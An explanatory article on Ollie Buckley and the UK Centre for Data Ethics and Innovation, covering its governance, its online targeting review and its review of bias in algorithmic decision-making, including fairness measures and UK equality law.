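# Ollie Buckley, the UK Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and AI assurance

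## Who is Ollie Buckley, and how did the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation work?

Ollie Buckley is a British consultant on AI and technology policy and a former civil servant. He was the founding executive director of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which the UK government created in 2018 to advise it on governing data and artificial intelligence. He ran the CDEI's staff and programme, while a part-time chair, Roger Taylor, led a board of outside experts. During Buckley's time the CDEI published two long policy reviews, one on online targeting (using data about people to decide which adverts, posts or search results each of them sees) and one on bias in algorithmic decisions. It also mapped the risks and opportunities of AI in five sectors and began a programme on AI assurance, which means measuring and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy so that others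 can rely on the result. The CDEI has since been renamed, and it no longer has a board or exists as a separate unit.

### From consultancy to the CDEI

Buckley took a degree in Philosophy, Politics and Economics at Oxford and then became a strategy consultant. He worked at Monitor Group for foreign governments and large multinationals, according to an older profile by Cambridge University's Centre for Science and Policy, where he was a policy fellow. In 2010 he joined the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, where he worked on social care and then on the "Big Society", the government's agenda for encouraging voluntary and community action. He moved into data policy when he joined the Government Digital Service, which runs the state's digital programmes. He led work there on open data and on what the Centre for Science and Policy's *Oliver Buckley* page calls "a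 new social contract between the citizen and state on data".

His next job was at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), as deputy director for the Digital Charter and data ethics. DCMS set up the CDEI, and ministers described it as a core part of the Digital Charter, their programme to agree norms and rules for the online world. So Buckley probably helped design the body he went on to run, though it is unclear how much he contributed because the founding papers carry only ministers' names.

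By 6 March 2019, Buckley led the staff of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). According to its minutes for that day, he gave an update as "Head of CDEI Team" on the set-up phase, which ran from 2018 into early 2019. By July the press was calling him executive director. In February 2021, while he still held the post, DCMS advertised it at a higher civil service grade, with a salary of up to £115,000 and a staff of up to 50, as Civil Service World reported in *DCMS upgrades Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation role* (2021).

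Buckley's last recorded board meeting was on 20 May 2021. Taylor thanked him for his work establishing the centre and welcomed his successor, Felicity Burch, according to the minutes (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2021). Burch was director of innovation and digital at the Confederation of British Industry, the employers' organisation (City A.M., *Government's data ethics centre poaches CBI digital director as new lead*). She was due to start in August, and a deputy, Jessica Smith, agreed to cover the gap. Buckley therefore left between late May and August 2021.

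### What the centre was for

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) opened a public consultation on the new body in June 2018. *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018) argued that Britain already had data protection law and sector regulators, but no body with the permanent job of noticing when these failed to cover a new use of data or AI. DCMS proposed three functions: to analyse risks and anticipate gaps in regulation, to agree and articulate best practice, and to advise the government on what to do. It also listed six themes for early projects, including targeting and fairness, which became the subjects of the two big reviews.

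The centre would not regulate anything itself. DCMS thought any new legal powers should usually go to existing regulators, because the use of a technology in medicine or finance often needs governing more than the technology itself. Taylor later made the same point to MPs, saying that the financial regulator is responsible for the financial system "whether it is done by humans or machines" and that nobody can separate the machine part and give it to someone else.

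More than a hundred organisations and individuals responded to the consultation. Some businesses thought the plan put too much emphasis on ethics and too little on innovation. Charities and academics worried that a body with close links to industry might fail to challenge unethical practice. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) replied in November, in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), that ethics and innovation support each other, and it made only limited changes. Still, the final terms of reference omit two items from the June draft: setting high-level ethical principles for the use of data and AI, and reporting regularly to Parliament on whether regulation was adequate. Instead, the centre would send an annual report to the Secretary of State, who would lay it before Parliament.

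DCMS did strengthen one of its own obligations. In June it had offered to answer the centre's recommendations once a year, and in November it promised to respond to substantive ones within six months. It missed that deadline with the CDEI's first big report, the targeting review, which came out in February 2020. In May 2021 the board was still looking at a draft of the government's response.

Beyond that promise, the CDEI had little power over anyone. When an MP asked Taylor in February 2019 what powers he had if the Department for Work and Pensions refused to cooperate, he replied, "None, apart from the power to say this is what has occurred" (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2019). He did not want to ask for more powers until the CDEI had tested whether persuasion worked. He said police forces and others seemed keen to share what they were doing, but that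 it was still early. The budget for the first full year was £2.5 million, and Taylor thought the centre would need more to cover everything the public might reasonably expect of it. According to its *Two year review* (2021), the CDEI grew from 3 staff in 2018 to 46 in 2021, by which time its budget was £4.5 million.

### The statute that never came

In 2018 ministers also promised to secure the CDEI's status as an independent adviser through an Act of Parliament. DCMS called this critical to the centre's "long term capacity, independence and authority". Until then the CDEI would be an expert committee of DCMS, staffed by the department's civil servants and with no legal personality of its own.

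Taylor hoped ministers would take the matter up early in 2020. In April 2019 Buckley told the board that the centre needed to be ready for the change, and members noted that the planned Online Harms Bill might provide for it (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2019). The plan then made little progress. In January 2021 DCMS hired consultants on a £350,000 contract to advise on what form the centre should take (Contracts Finder, 2021). At that month's board meeting, some members again argued for a statute, perhaps with accountability to Parliament, saying it would bring permanence and authority (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2021).

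Ministers decided against it. On 10 September 2021, the government gave the CDEI a new primary role, "operationalising government's data and AI policy", in a statement that the UK Parliament published as *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021). Ministers said the status of an expert committee was adequate for that role. They also dropped the requirement for the CDEI to report to Parliament separately from DCMS.

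Taylor told MPs in 2019 that the lack of a statute would not make "the blindest bit of difference" in practice, because the board would behave independently whatever its legal form, though he agreed that securing independence in law was the right thing to do. He may well have been right about the day-to-day conduct of the reviews. But without a statute, ministers could change the centre's purpose by written statement, and close its board two years later, without first going back to Parliament as a statute would have required.

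### Who decided what

Ministers controlled the CDEI's funding. The Secretary of State appointed its chair and board and had to agree its annual work programme. The government commissioned the two large reviews and announced them in the 2018 Autumn Budget, although Taylor described them as the outcome of discussions between the centre, the Treasury and DCMS. The Secretary of State could also ask the CDEI to look at a further issue at any time, and the centre would then consider whether it could do something useful.

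The Royal Society (2018) welcomed Taylor's appointment that June. He worked two or three days a week for the CDEI alongside his work for the exams regulator Ofqual. He set the CDEI's strategic direction and answered to the Secretary of State for its performance. The board mixed technical people, such as Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute, with figures Taylor thought the public would trust, such as the Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft. Under the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Centre for Data Ethics (CDEI) 2 Year Strategy* (2019), the board oversaw the CDEI's work and recommendations and was accountable for them.

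The board took an active part in the Centre's work, approving budgets, choosing among proposed projects and reading drafts. In January 2020 it discussed the targeting report and gave staff comments to incorporate before publication, according to its minutes (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2020). It played a larger part in the bias review. At the September 2020 meeting, members wanted the text to make clear that a technology is not fair merely because it is unbiased. They agreed to publish as soon as possible and decided that the preface should come from the board as a whole, according to that month's minutes (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2020).

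Buckley appears in these records as a manager. He reported on recruitment, presented the forward plan, briefed the board on literature reviews and possible partners, and proposed when and how to launch the targeting report. The January 2020 minutes list him as an observer. Formally the staff reported to the board, but they were also DCMS employees, so Buckley, as their director, had ties to both. In September 2020 the board agreed that the CDEI should continue to pursue independence from government. Eight months later, at that last meeting, Buckley described changes to how the CDEI worked, including a closer relationship with DCMS.

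A claim in a CDEI report from these years is therefore the CDEI's position, and Taylor and the board answered for it. Buckley directed the staff who did the research and drafting. He very likely influenced the result, but his contribution cannot be separated from his team's in the minutes. Only views he signed his name to, or that a reporter or minute-taker attributed to him, should be credited to him personally. The dates of the *Two year review* could mislead, because it covers his tenure but appeared in July 2021, during the handover, with a foreword by Taylor.

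### The speech in the City

Buckley set out his own view in a speech to finance professionals in the City of London on 2 July 2019. He was speaking at the launch of a report on AI in financial services by the law firm Pinsent Masons and the industry body Innovate Finance. Global Government Forum covered the speech in *UK data ethics chief warns of threat to public trust* (2019).

He mainly argued that the benefits of AI depend on public trust. He said the technology could make services better and fairer in every sector, but its success would depend on how it affected citizens, and there would be a problem if people "suspect that these technologies are working against them, instead of for them". He thought finance was especially exposed because it relies on trust, which is fragile.

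Buckley then put two dilemmas to the audience. First, if a bank can use AI to identify vulnerable customers from their transactions, or gambling addicts from their online spending patterns, should it do so and step in to protect them? The bank might have a responsibility to act, or doing so might be "a gross infringement of personal privacy". Second, better prediction in insurance can lower premiums for some customers and raise them to prohibitive levels for others. He asked whether that is acceptable, and in what circumstances. In the reported parts of the speech, he answered neither question.

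He was more definite about Britain's position. He said the country could excel at good governance and was a global financial centre "in no small part thanks to our regulation". If it governed AI in finance the same way, he said, it could write rules that other countries would take as a standard.

Much of this was already DCMS policy. DCMS had argued in its 2018 consultation that ethical use produces trust, trust produces demand for new products, and a reputation for good rules attracts investment. Buckley's examples are more interesting than this reasoning because they fit it badly. A more accurate insurance model can work exactly as intended, yet the customers it prices out have no reason to trust it more for being accurate, so governing it well means deciding who loses out. DCMS had conceded in only one sentence of the consultation that the centre might sometimes need to clarify trade-offs,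 but Buckley gave them most of his attention.

*Reflections from Roger Taylor* (Taylor, 2021), which looks back on the CDEI's surveys during the pandemic, reports that only 8 per cent of people believed the government's use of data about them benefited them directly. Taylor blamed this for what the CDEI called "tenuous trust", meaning that people are willing to let government use data but that this willingness disappears quickly once someone raises a concern. This supports Buckley's point that people ask whose side a technology is on, at least where the state is the user. Taylor also said the surveys showed that belief in effective regulation is key to public trust. But part of his remedy was to give people services they would notice and like, such as help with finding a job or managing a pension, which rules alone cannot provide.

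Elsewhere Buckley's recorded remarks are mostly the minute-takers' paraphrases, and they deal with hiring, budgets and preparations for the statute.

### Snapshots and the AI Barometer

The CDEI also wanted to produce work more quickly than its reviews. In March 2019, the board worried that its papers might be too long to be timely and too short to be thorough. It concluded that short projects could bring together the relevant information without making recommendations.

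The snapshot papers came out of that discussion. They were short briefings on immediate public concerns, and the board asked for them to take about eight minutes to read. The staff brought a draft on deepfakes (synthetic video or audio that shows people doing or saying things they never did) to the April meeting. The members liked it and approved a series, along with two longer "zoom-in" projects on ethical data sharing and facial recognition. The case for the facial recognition project was that earlier research had mostly looked at policing, even as the technology spread to identity checks and social media. In his July speech Buckley listed facial recognition and the role of AI in insurance among the "hot topic issues" the centre was working on.

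The AI Barometer was a more ambitious project, in which the CDEI assessed the opportunities and risks of AI in each sector and the obstacles to using it well. The first edition, published in June 2020, covered five sectors. Taylor had warned MPs that his budget was too small to find out exactly where organisations across the whole economy were using algorithms. The team instead used a survey and panels for each sector. A steering group of board members pressed for more prominent use of the survey results and more comparison between sectors. The Barometer is therefore better evidence of what informed people were worried about in early 2020 than of how often AI was doing harm. The board saw value in ranking risks and opportunities against each other, but cautioned that such work needed proper resources.

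Taylor later singled out access to data among the barriers, citing the Barometer when he called it a significant obstacle to responsible innovation. The CDEI's work on data sharing in the public sector, published a month after the Barometer, suggests why. Officials often held data back, even where the benefit of sharing was clear, because they had poor infrastructure or did not know when data protection law allowed them to share.

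### After Buckley

Taylor, who left at about the same time as Buckley, thought the UK had "lost ground" since 2019. He still believed in the UK's model, in which sector regulators lead and a central expert body supports them, but he saw growing support, led by the EU, for overarching AI laws and new AI regulators.

The ministerial statement of September 2021 brought in a new board, whose members included Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The board had a narrower role, which was to support the objectives of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) under terms that the Secretary of State approved and the CDEI published. It closed on 9 September 2023. The CDEI's official farewell, *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), explains only that the members' terms had ended. One member, the legal scholar Marion Oswald, wrote there of the board's "disbanding" and hoped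 that the CDEI would keep its distinct identity.

Five months later, on 6 February 2024, the CDEI, by then part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), was renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a title that the government said reflected its mission more accurately. In January 2025 DSIT folded the unit into an expanded Government Digital Service and a new AI Opportunities Unit, as the unit announced in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). Ian Murray, a DSIT minister, told Parliament in October 2025 that the remit had not changed with the 2024 renaming, though the functions had evolved since 2018. His answer is on the website Parallel Parliament under *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025).

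In July 2026 the government abolished DSIT as well. AI policy went to the Cabinet Office, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The Government Digital Service went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. Some of the CDEI's old work has thus returned to a department with the same name as the one that founded it, while AI policy is elsewhere. The Institute for Government, a think tank, has criticised that split, pointing out that the new AI minister's responsibilities fall across two departments, neither of which houses the Government Digital Service.

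## What did the centre recommend about online targeting, and what became of it?

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) made its first formal recommendations to government on 4 February 2020, at the end of its review of online targeting, which covered personalised advertising and content recommendation. Roger Taylor signed the foreword to the final report, *Online targeting* (2020). The report's conclusions are the CDEI's, not Buckley's own.

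### How a targeting system works

Both uses work the same way. The system collects data about a person, such as their searches, clicks and location, and adds guesses about things they never disclosed. It compares them with similar people and predicts how they would respond to each item it could show. It then shows the items with the best predicted result and uses the person's response to improve later predictions. The company running the system decides what counts as a good result. A company that wants fast growth may count clicks, while one that wants people to stay for years may count how long they spend reading an article.

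Online adverts are often chosen by auction. When someone opens a web page, the publisher offers the advertising space to many advertisers at once, along with information about the visitor. Each advertiser bids according to what that visitor is worth to it, and the highest bid wins, all in an instant. On a platform such as Facebook, advertisers can instead pick an audience using the platform's own data. They can also upload a list of their customers and ask for "lookalikes", the users who most resemble those customers. Facebook could narrow these to the closest 1 per cent of its users.

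Recommendation systems rank a platform's content separately for each user. Some look for items similar to those the user has viewed, others for items that similar users liked, and many do both. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation gave the example of a system that links a video about Thai red curry to one about green curry because viewers often go from one to the other. If enough viewers went on to watch funny cats, the system would link curry to cats as well, because it follows viewing patterns without any understanding of what the videos show. For the same reason, it cannot detect that its recommendations are leading someone towards increasingly extreme material unless a person has labelled that material.

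The two uses also reinforce each other. Good recommendations keep people on a platform for longer, which gives it more data about them and more chances to show them adverts.

### What the public thought

The CDEI hired the polling company Ipsos MORI to find out what people thought of online targeting. Because few people know how targeting works, the researchers began with a public dialogue, in which participants learn about a subject before giving their views. Ipsos MORI's *Public Attitudes Towards Online Targeting* (2020) reports that 147 people met twice, three weeks apart, at seven locations in June and July 2019. Of these, 87 attended full-day workshops in London, Tamworth and Cardiff. The other 60 attended evening sessions for particular groups: teenagers, people from ethnic minorities, people in financial difficulty and people with experience of mental health problems.

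Most participants liked the convenience of targeting, and when asked to design an online service they included some personalisation. Participants, even those who considered themselves "data savvy", were shocked by how much targeting there was. They worried most about its effect on vulnerable people, but rarely considered themselves vulnerable. Six partly blamed online recommendations for close relatives gradually taking up more extreme views about anorexia or conspiracy theories. Many participants at first wanted to ban false or violent content, but support for bans fell once they discussed who would decide what was false, and most came to prefer making such content less prominent.

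An online survey followed in December 2019 and January 2020, in two waves of about 2,200 adults aged 16 to 75. Its best-known result is that 61 per cent wanted an independent regulator to oversee targeting, while 17 per cent preferred to leave improvement to the industry. Another 15 per cent agreed with both statements equally or with neither. *UK AI watchdog reckons social media firms should be more transparent* (2020), an article on the trade site Telecoms.com, reported the CDEI's finding of strong support for regulation and added, "but then it would". The full question, printed in Ipsos MORI's *Public Attitudes Towards Online Targeting Annex* (2020), was fairer than that remark implies, because it gave a drawback for each option. Regulation would place a greater burden on organisations, and leaving improvement to the industry would mean trusting that it was doing enough.

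Some of the other survey figures need qualifying. Only 28 per cent trusted social media companies to target people responsibly, but about half trusted search engines, streaming services and online shops, so the low figure does not apply to platforms in general. The CDEI reported that 68 per cent thought public services should use personal data to target services and advice, but this included the 49 per cent of the sample who chose an answer that also called for more individual control and stricter rules. It also wrote that only 7 per cent expected targeting systems to use information about who people interact with. The question asked for the *main* criteria, so others may have thought this information played a smaller part.

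A survey like this can show which of two short statements people prefer, and how opinion differs between uses of targeting. 82 per cent accepted the NHS targeting people who would benefit from a flu jab, but 19 per cent accepted a gambling company looking for likely customers. The survey cannot show whether targeting harms anyone or whether a regulator would make it safer, and an online sample leaves out people who are not online. The dialogue was meant to explain why people hold their views, not to count them, and the discussion leaned towards seven topics that the CDEI had picked in advance. Discrimination, one of the review's three main themes, did not come up until interviewers raised it with five participants afterwards.

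### Is targeting harmful?

The CDEI called the evidence of harm contested. It had some experiments showing that targeting can influence people, but they did not show that it makes people ill or extreme. In one, people were 40 per cent more likely to click on adverts matched to personality traits inferred from their Facebook data. In another, Facebook showed some users slightly more cheerful or gloomy posts, and their own posts shifted slightly the same way.

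The CDEI had less evidence on the larger social questions. It cited a Massachusetts Institute of Technology finding that false news stories were 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted than true ones. But users decide what to retweet, so the finding is weak evidence about what algorithms show them. The CDEI acknowledged that studies of "filter bubbles" conflicted, and that nobody could say how much polarised content was due to targeting and how much to human psychology. Some platforms told it that they had changed their practices since the incidents it described.

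The CDEI said the evidence was thin because the platforms held most of the relevant data and shared little of it. Facebook had agreed in 2018 to supply data to independent academics through a partnership called Social Science One. It then failed to provide essential parts of the data, citing privacy, a reason the researchers disputed.

### Eight regulators and the gaps between them

The CDEI then asked whether existing regulators could deal with the risks. It looked at eight, and each covered some part of the problem.

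The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had the widest reach, because nearly all targeting uses personal data. But data protection relies heavily on consent, and few people understand what they are agreeing to. Even those who do may be harmed, because they can willingly accept each recommendation and still end up with an outcome they never chose. Judging whether a recommendation system is good also means weighing privacy against free expression, which the CDEI thought might go beyond the ICO's remit.

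The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was already studying the market power of Google and Facebook. More competition might push platforms to become safer, or it might make them compete harder for users' attention. In its *Response to Interim Report*, a letter to the CMA, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) supported the authority's work but doubted that competition would address the risks to users, at least in the short term.

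Ofcom, the communications regulator, was about to gain powers over video-sharing sites, but not over other posts by users. Facebook and YouTube were in any case regulated from Ireland. The Advertising Standards Authority was funded by industry, had no legal power to demand information, and put the main responsibility on advertisers rather than platforms. The Electoral Commission could not make platforms explain how they had targeted political adverts, and its largest fine was £20,000. The Equality and Human Rights Commission could investigate discriminatory job adverts but could not pursue every breach. The Gambling Commission and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) each covered a single industry, though the CDEI admired the FCA's power to commission reports on a firm from outside experts.

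Self-regulation by the platforms looked no better. After several months working with Facebook, a French government team had concluded that public authorities knew little more about the company's systems than ordinary users did.

### The recommendations

The CDEI grouped its proposals under accountability, transparency and user empowerment.

To make platforms accountable, the CDEI wanted the regulator that ministers were planning for online harms to oversee targeting through a code of practice. The regulator would take a "systemic" approach, examining the processes a company uses to target content rather than ruling on individual posts. Platforms would have to record what their systems were for, assess the risks, and justify their decisions. The regulator could demand information and send in independent experts to audit a platform, and it would have a legal duty to protect free expression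 and privacy. The code would cover advertising as well as users' posts. The CDEI also asked for formal coordination between regulators and a separate code for targeting by the public sector.

Under transparency, the regulator would be able to make platforms give independent researchers secure access to their data, for research of real public importance. The CDEI suggested that a separate expert body should decide who got access, so that the regulator would not be choosing research that bore on its own interests. Platforms would also have to keep public archives of three kinds of advert:

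- political adverts, with who paid, how much, whom they aimed at and who saw them;
- adverts for jobs, credit and housing, with the age and sex of the people who saw them, so that outsiders could look for unlawful discrimination;
- adverts for age-restricted products such as alcohol and gambling, with the ages of the people who saw them.

The proposals on user empowerment were more tentative. The CDEI backed the CMA's proposed "fairness by design" duty, which would require platforms to present privacy choices in a way that helps people make them. It asked for clearer labels on election adverts. It also wanted government to support "data intermediaries", organisations that would manage people's data and preferences for them across many services. It admitted, however, that attempts to set these up had had little success.

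The CDEI proposed no specific restrictions on targeting. Others had called for limits on lookalike audiences, a minimum size for the group an advert could target, or bans on certain kinds of data, such as psychological profiles. The CDEI thought that targeting was useful, that most people did not want it stopped, and that the harms were too poorly understood to say which practices to prohibit. It preferred to open the systems to inspection first, and expected that the regulator might set stricter requirements as the regulator learned more.

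That answers critics who think targeting may cause harm later, but it is a weaker answer to those who object to the data collection itself. The campaign group Privacy International had told the review that targeting was "virtually inescapable" and that people could not know where their data ended up. On that view, the wrong has already happened by the time an advert appears, and no study of the advert's effects is needed to show it. The CDEI largely left data rights to the ICO, so it never really settled this argument.

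Industry worried about cost, commercial secrets and users' privacy. In response, the CDEI proposed that the regulator should concentrate on the riskiest services and avoid favouring large firms over small ones, and that platforms should be able to appeal against decisions to release data. Approved researchers might be limited to working on secure computers, as they already were with sensitive official statistics.

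### What the government took up

The government replied on 5 July 2021, 17 months after the report, although ministers had promised a reply within six months. By then it had already announced much of the relevant policy, including a draft Online Safety Bill that May. The UK government's *Appendix B* (2021) went through the recommendations and described what the government was doing in each area.

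Of the centre's recommendations, the government adopted systemic regulation most fully. Under its plans, Ofcom would be the regulator, and companies would have to assess the risks from their algorithms and take proportionate steps to reduce them. They could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of global turnover. Ofcom could also require a report from a "skilled person", a power much like the FCA's, which the CDEI had admired. Both Ofcom and the companies would have duties to protect free expression and privacy. The government said Ofcom would not have to write a separate code on targeting.

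Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023. By then ministers had dropped the planned duties on legal content harmful to adults, which included much of what had worried people in the dialogue. Protection for children went further. Under Ofcom's codes, in force since July 2025, risky services should keep harmful material out of children's recommendation feeds.

The CDEI was not responsible for all of this. Ministers had proposed a duty of care and an independent regulator in April 2019, ten months before the report, and the CDEI designed its recommendations to fit that plan. The charity Carnegie UK Trust had also argued for a duty of care. The government said that the CDEI's evidence had informed policy during the review, so the CDEI probably had some influence on the details. The proposals that went beyond existing plans are a better test of its influence, and most of those fared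 worse.

The CDEI wanted the duty of care to cover online advertising, but the government left it out and sent the question to a separate review, the Online Advertising Programme. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires the largest platforms and search engines to act against fraudulent paid adverts, but it does not generally regulate how advertisers target people.

The government welcomed the advert archives that some social media companies had set up and encouraged the companies to publish more, but it did not announce a duty to provide archives. The CDEI had found voluntary archives inadequate because platforms defined "political" differently and revealed too little about targeting. Neither the Online Safety Act nor the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires archives. The Elections Act 2022 gave voters a narrower form of transparency by requiring digital political adverts to name whoever is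 behind them, but the adverts do not have to explain why a particular voter is seeing them.

Several smaller proposals reappeared in a different form. The UK government pointed to its general guidance on automated decisions rather than creating a code for public sector targeting. It welcomed a forum that regulators had set up to coordinate their digital work. It planned to address some of the same issues as "fairness by design" in a code of conduct for the most powerful technology firms, and said it was still considering how data intermediaries might help.

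Progress on researchers' access to data has been slow. In 2021 the government proposed only that Ofcom report on how much access researchers had and how they might get more, possibly followed by guidance. The 2023 Act made the report compulsory, and Ofcom published it in July 2025. One of its options was an independent intermediary to manage access, close to what the CDEI had suggested five years earlier. A month before the report, the Data (Use and Access) Act had given ministers the power to make platforms provide information for independent research into online safety, but platforms don't have to provide anything under that power until a minister makes regulations. This delay matters more than the others because the CDEI had argued against restricting targeting on the understanding that outsiders would soon be able to study it.

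## What did the centre find about bias in algorithmic decisions?

The CDEI's other large review, *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making*, looked at decisions that can change someone's life, unlike most of those in online targeting. They include whether someone gets a job interview, a loan or help from social services. The pandemic delayed the review's publication until 27 November 2020. Its findings, again, are the CDEI's rather than Buckley's.

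The CDEI used "bias" to mean a skew in results that is also unfair. It found clear evidence that algorithms can produce such results, often by copying human prejudice. It could not say whether algorithmic decisions are more or less biased than the human decisions they replace.

A case from 1988 shows why that comparison is hard to make. The Commission for Racial Equality found a British medical school guilty of discrimination because its computer program for choosing interviewees was biased against women and people with non-European names. The school had built the program to match its admissions staff's decisions, and it did so at least 90 per cent of the time. Yet the school admitted a higher proportion of non-European students than most other London medical schools. The CDEI thought the staff's bias would probably never have been demonstrated without the program.

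### How bias gets in

A model that learns from past decisions also learns the prejudice in them. Amazon tested a recruitment system trained on data about its existing employees, found that it consistently gave women's CVs lower ratings, and never put it into use. Past data can also record something other than what the user wants to predict. A police force may want to know who will reoffend, but its records show only who was caught. If officers arrest one group more readily, the model will rate that group as riskier even if its members behave like everyone else. That rating may then lead to more patrols and more arrests, which go back into the data.

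The CDEI blamed unbalanced training data, in which some groups barely appear, for many of the reported failures of facial recognition on darker-skinned faces.

Bias can also enter through a feature that acts as a proxy for one of the nine protected characteristics in the Equality Act 2010, such as race, sex or disability. Postcode is the usual example, because it correlates with race.

Designers can cause bias without using prejudiced data. Some systems place job adverts wherever they will get the most engagement for the money. Advertising to women costs more, so these systems show the adverts to men more often.

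Finally, the people who receive a model's output can reintroduce bias. An official may follow a risk score without thinking, or ignore it only when it contradicts a prejudice. The CDEI therefore wanted organisations to test the whole decision, including how people use the output.

### Why deleting the data does not help

Removing sex or race from the data often fails to remove bias, as happened in car insurance. UK insurers used to charge men more because men made more expensive claims, until the European Court of Justice ruled that insurers could not set prices by sex. Insurers then used other information, such as occupation, car model and engine size, and some tracked how customers drove. Men still paid significantly more. Part of that gap may be justified, since engine size affects the cost of damage but is also correlated with the driver's sex. The CDEI said that no court had settled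 when pricing by risk becomes discrimination by proxy.

Deleting data on characteristics such as sex also makes bias harder to find. A bank that does not know which applicants are women cannot check whether it refuses them more often. The CDEI therefore wanted more organisations to collect such data, keep it out of the model and use it to test the results.

Several organisations told the CDEI that data protection law forbade them from using sensitive data to monitor equality. In fact, the Data Protection Act 2018 allows this, as long as they do not use the data under that provision to make decisions about individuals. Organisations also had better reasons to hesitate, since customers might distrust a request for such data and a company might discover evidence of its own past discrimination. The CDEI suggested that a trusted third party could hold the data and run the tests.

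The public may be more willing to share demographic data than companies expect. In a poll for the CDEI, more than 75 per cent of people said they would be comfortable telling a new employer their age and ethnicity to help prevent bias, and more than 65 per cent their sex, religion or disabilities (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, polling appendix to the review, 2020). But respondents were told that this was why the employer wanted the data, and applicants who doubt the employer's motives might answer differently.

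### Four measures of fairness

Once an organisation has the data, it must decide what a fair result would look like. The technology company Faculty, which the CDEI hired to compare methods, found four measures the most practical for developers:

- **Demographic parity:** the same proportion of each group is successful.
- **Conditional demographic parity:** the proportions are the same among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as income.
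- **Equalised odds:** qualified people have the same chance of success in every group, and unqualified people have the same chance of success in every group.
- **Calibration:** a score means the same thing in every group. If 60 per cent of the men with a certain score repay their loans, so do 60 per cent of the women.

All four measures compare groups. Others compare similar individuals, or test whether a person would have got the same decision had they belonged to another group. Testing this requires reliable knowledge of cause and effect, which organisations seldom have.

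An invented example shows why an organisation has to choose between the measures. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs, and 50 of the As and 20 of the Bs are qualified. A screen that makes no mistakes selects exactly those 70 people, so it satisfies equalised odds and calibration. But it selects 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, so it fails demographic parity.

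To equalise the rates without changing the number of jobs, the employer would have to select 35 people from each group. Even if it knew exactly who was qualified, it would reject 15 qualified people in group A and accept 15 unqualified people in group B. A qualified person would then have a 70 per cent chance of selection in group A and a 100 per cent chance in group B, which violates equalised odds.

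Real screens make mistakes, which creates another conflict, between equalised odds and calibration. Suppose the screen accepts 80 per cent of qualified people and 20 per cent of unqualified people in both groups, as equalised odds requires. From group A it accepts 40 qualified and 10 unqualified people, so four-fifths of those it accepts can do the job. From group B it accepts 16 qualified and 16 unqualified people, so only half can. Calibration fails because accepted people from group B are less likely to be qualified than accepted people from group A. As long as the screen is imperfect and the groups differ in the share of people who are qualified, the employer cannot fully satisfy both measures.

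This happened with COMPAS, a system used in American criminal justice to score how likely defendants are to reoffend. The scores were calibrated, meaning that among defendants with the same score, roughly the same proportion reoffended whatever their race. But the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were about twice as likely as white ones to have received a medium or high score. Both findings were true, but they supported opposite views of whether COMPAS was fair.

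The CDEI pointed out that neither measure accounts for whether police arrest one group more often. The invented example has the same weakness, because it assumes the figures of 50 and 20 are correct. If the employer's test of who is qualified undervalues group B, even the "perfect" screen repeats the error. A gap in results may mean that the test is wrong or that past injustice denied people the chance to qualify, and the arithmetic does not show which. The CDEI concluded that no measure suits every case and that data scientists should not choose the measure alone.

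### What the Equality Act allows

The law also limits that choice. Suppose group A are men and group B are women. The perfect screen applies the same test to everyone but passes far fewer women. Under the Equality Act 2010, that is indirect discrimination unless the employer can show the test is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, such as hiring people who can do the job.

Selecting 35 from each group would probably be worse in law. The employer would be turning away 15 qualified men because they were men, which is direct discrimination. Good intentions are generally no defence. The Act allows "positive action", such as encouraging more women to apply, but the CDEI said quotas based on a protected characteristic would usually be unlawful.

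Many technical fixes fall between these cases. The CDEI thought an employer could probably rebalance its training data so that everyone was properly represented, but that adjusting the pass mark for one sex was riskier. The CDEI could not give a general rule, because hardly anyone had challenged an algorithm under the Act in court. It also warned against relying on American software, which often applies a "four-fifths rule" that a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the most successful group's. The perfect screen fails that test badly, but the rule has no standing in UK law.

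Organisations still have good reason to check for bias. If the figures suggest discrimination, a court will assume it happened unless the organisation can prove otherwise. Public bodies must also consider equality in advance. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had failed in this duty, even though nobody had shown that its live facial recognition software was biased. The force had breached the duty by trying out the software without taking reasonable steps to find out whether it was biased by race or sex.

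The Act does not cover some kinds of unfair treatment, such as treating people worse because of their accent or a chance pattern that a model finds. If many employers buy the same software, it could reject the same person at all of them for such a reason. The CDEI nevertheless opposed a new regulator or a separate law for algorithms, because it thought these would set different standards for the same decision depending on whether a person or an algorithm made it. It wanted the government to issue guidance on the existing Act first, and to change the law if guidance was not enough.

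One of the review's three independent advisers thought this too cautious. In the Institute for the Future of Work's *Reviewing bias is welcome, but stopping the amplification of historic inequalities* (2020), the adviser welcomed many of the conclusions but said the report did "not go far enough", and blamed the terms of reference for relying on the word "bias", which people mainly associate with individual prejudice. The criticism is only partly fair, because the CDEI counted inherited inequality as a source of bias. But it set aside decisions that were arbitrary or unreasonable without being biased, and it did not study whether recruitment tools could predict who would do a job well, so a tool that rejected men and women equally at random would pass some of its tests.

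### Recruitment, finance, policing and local government

The CDEI studied four sectors, mainly through interviews, a call for evidence and commissioned research. This work showed what organisations were doing and what worried them, but the CDEI rarely measured bias in a working system.

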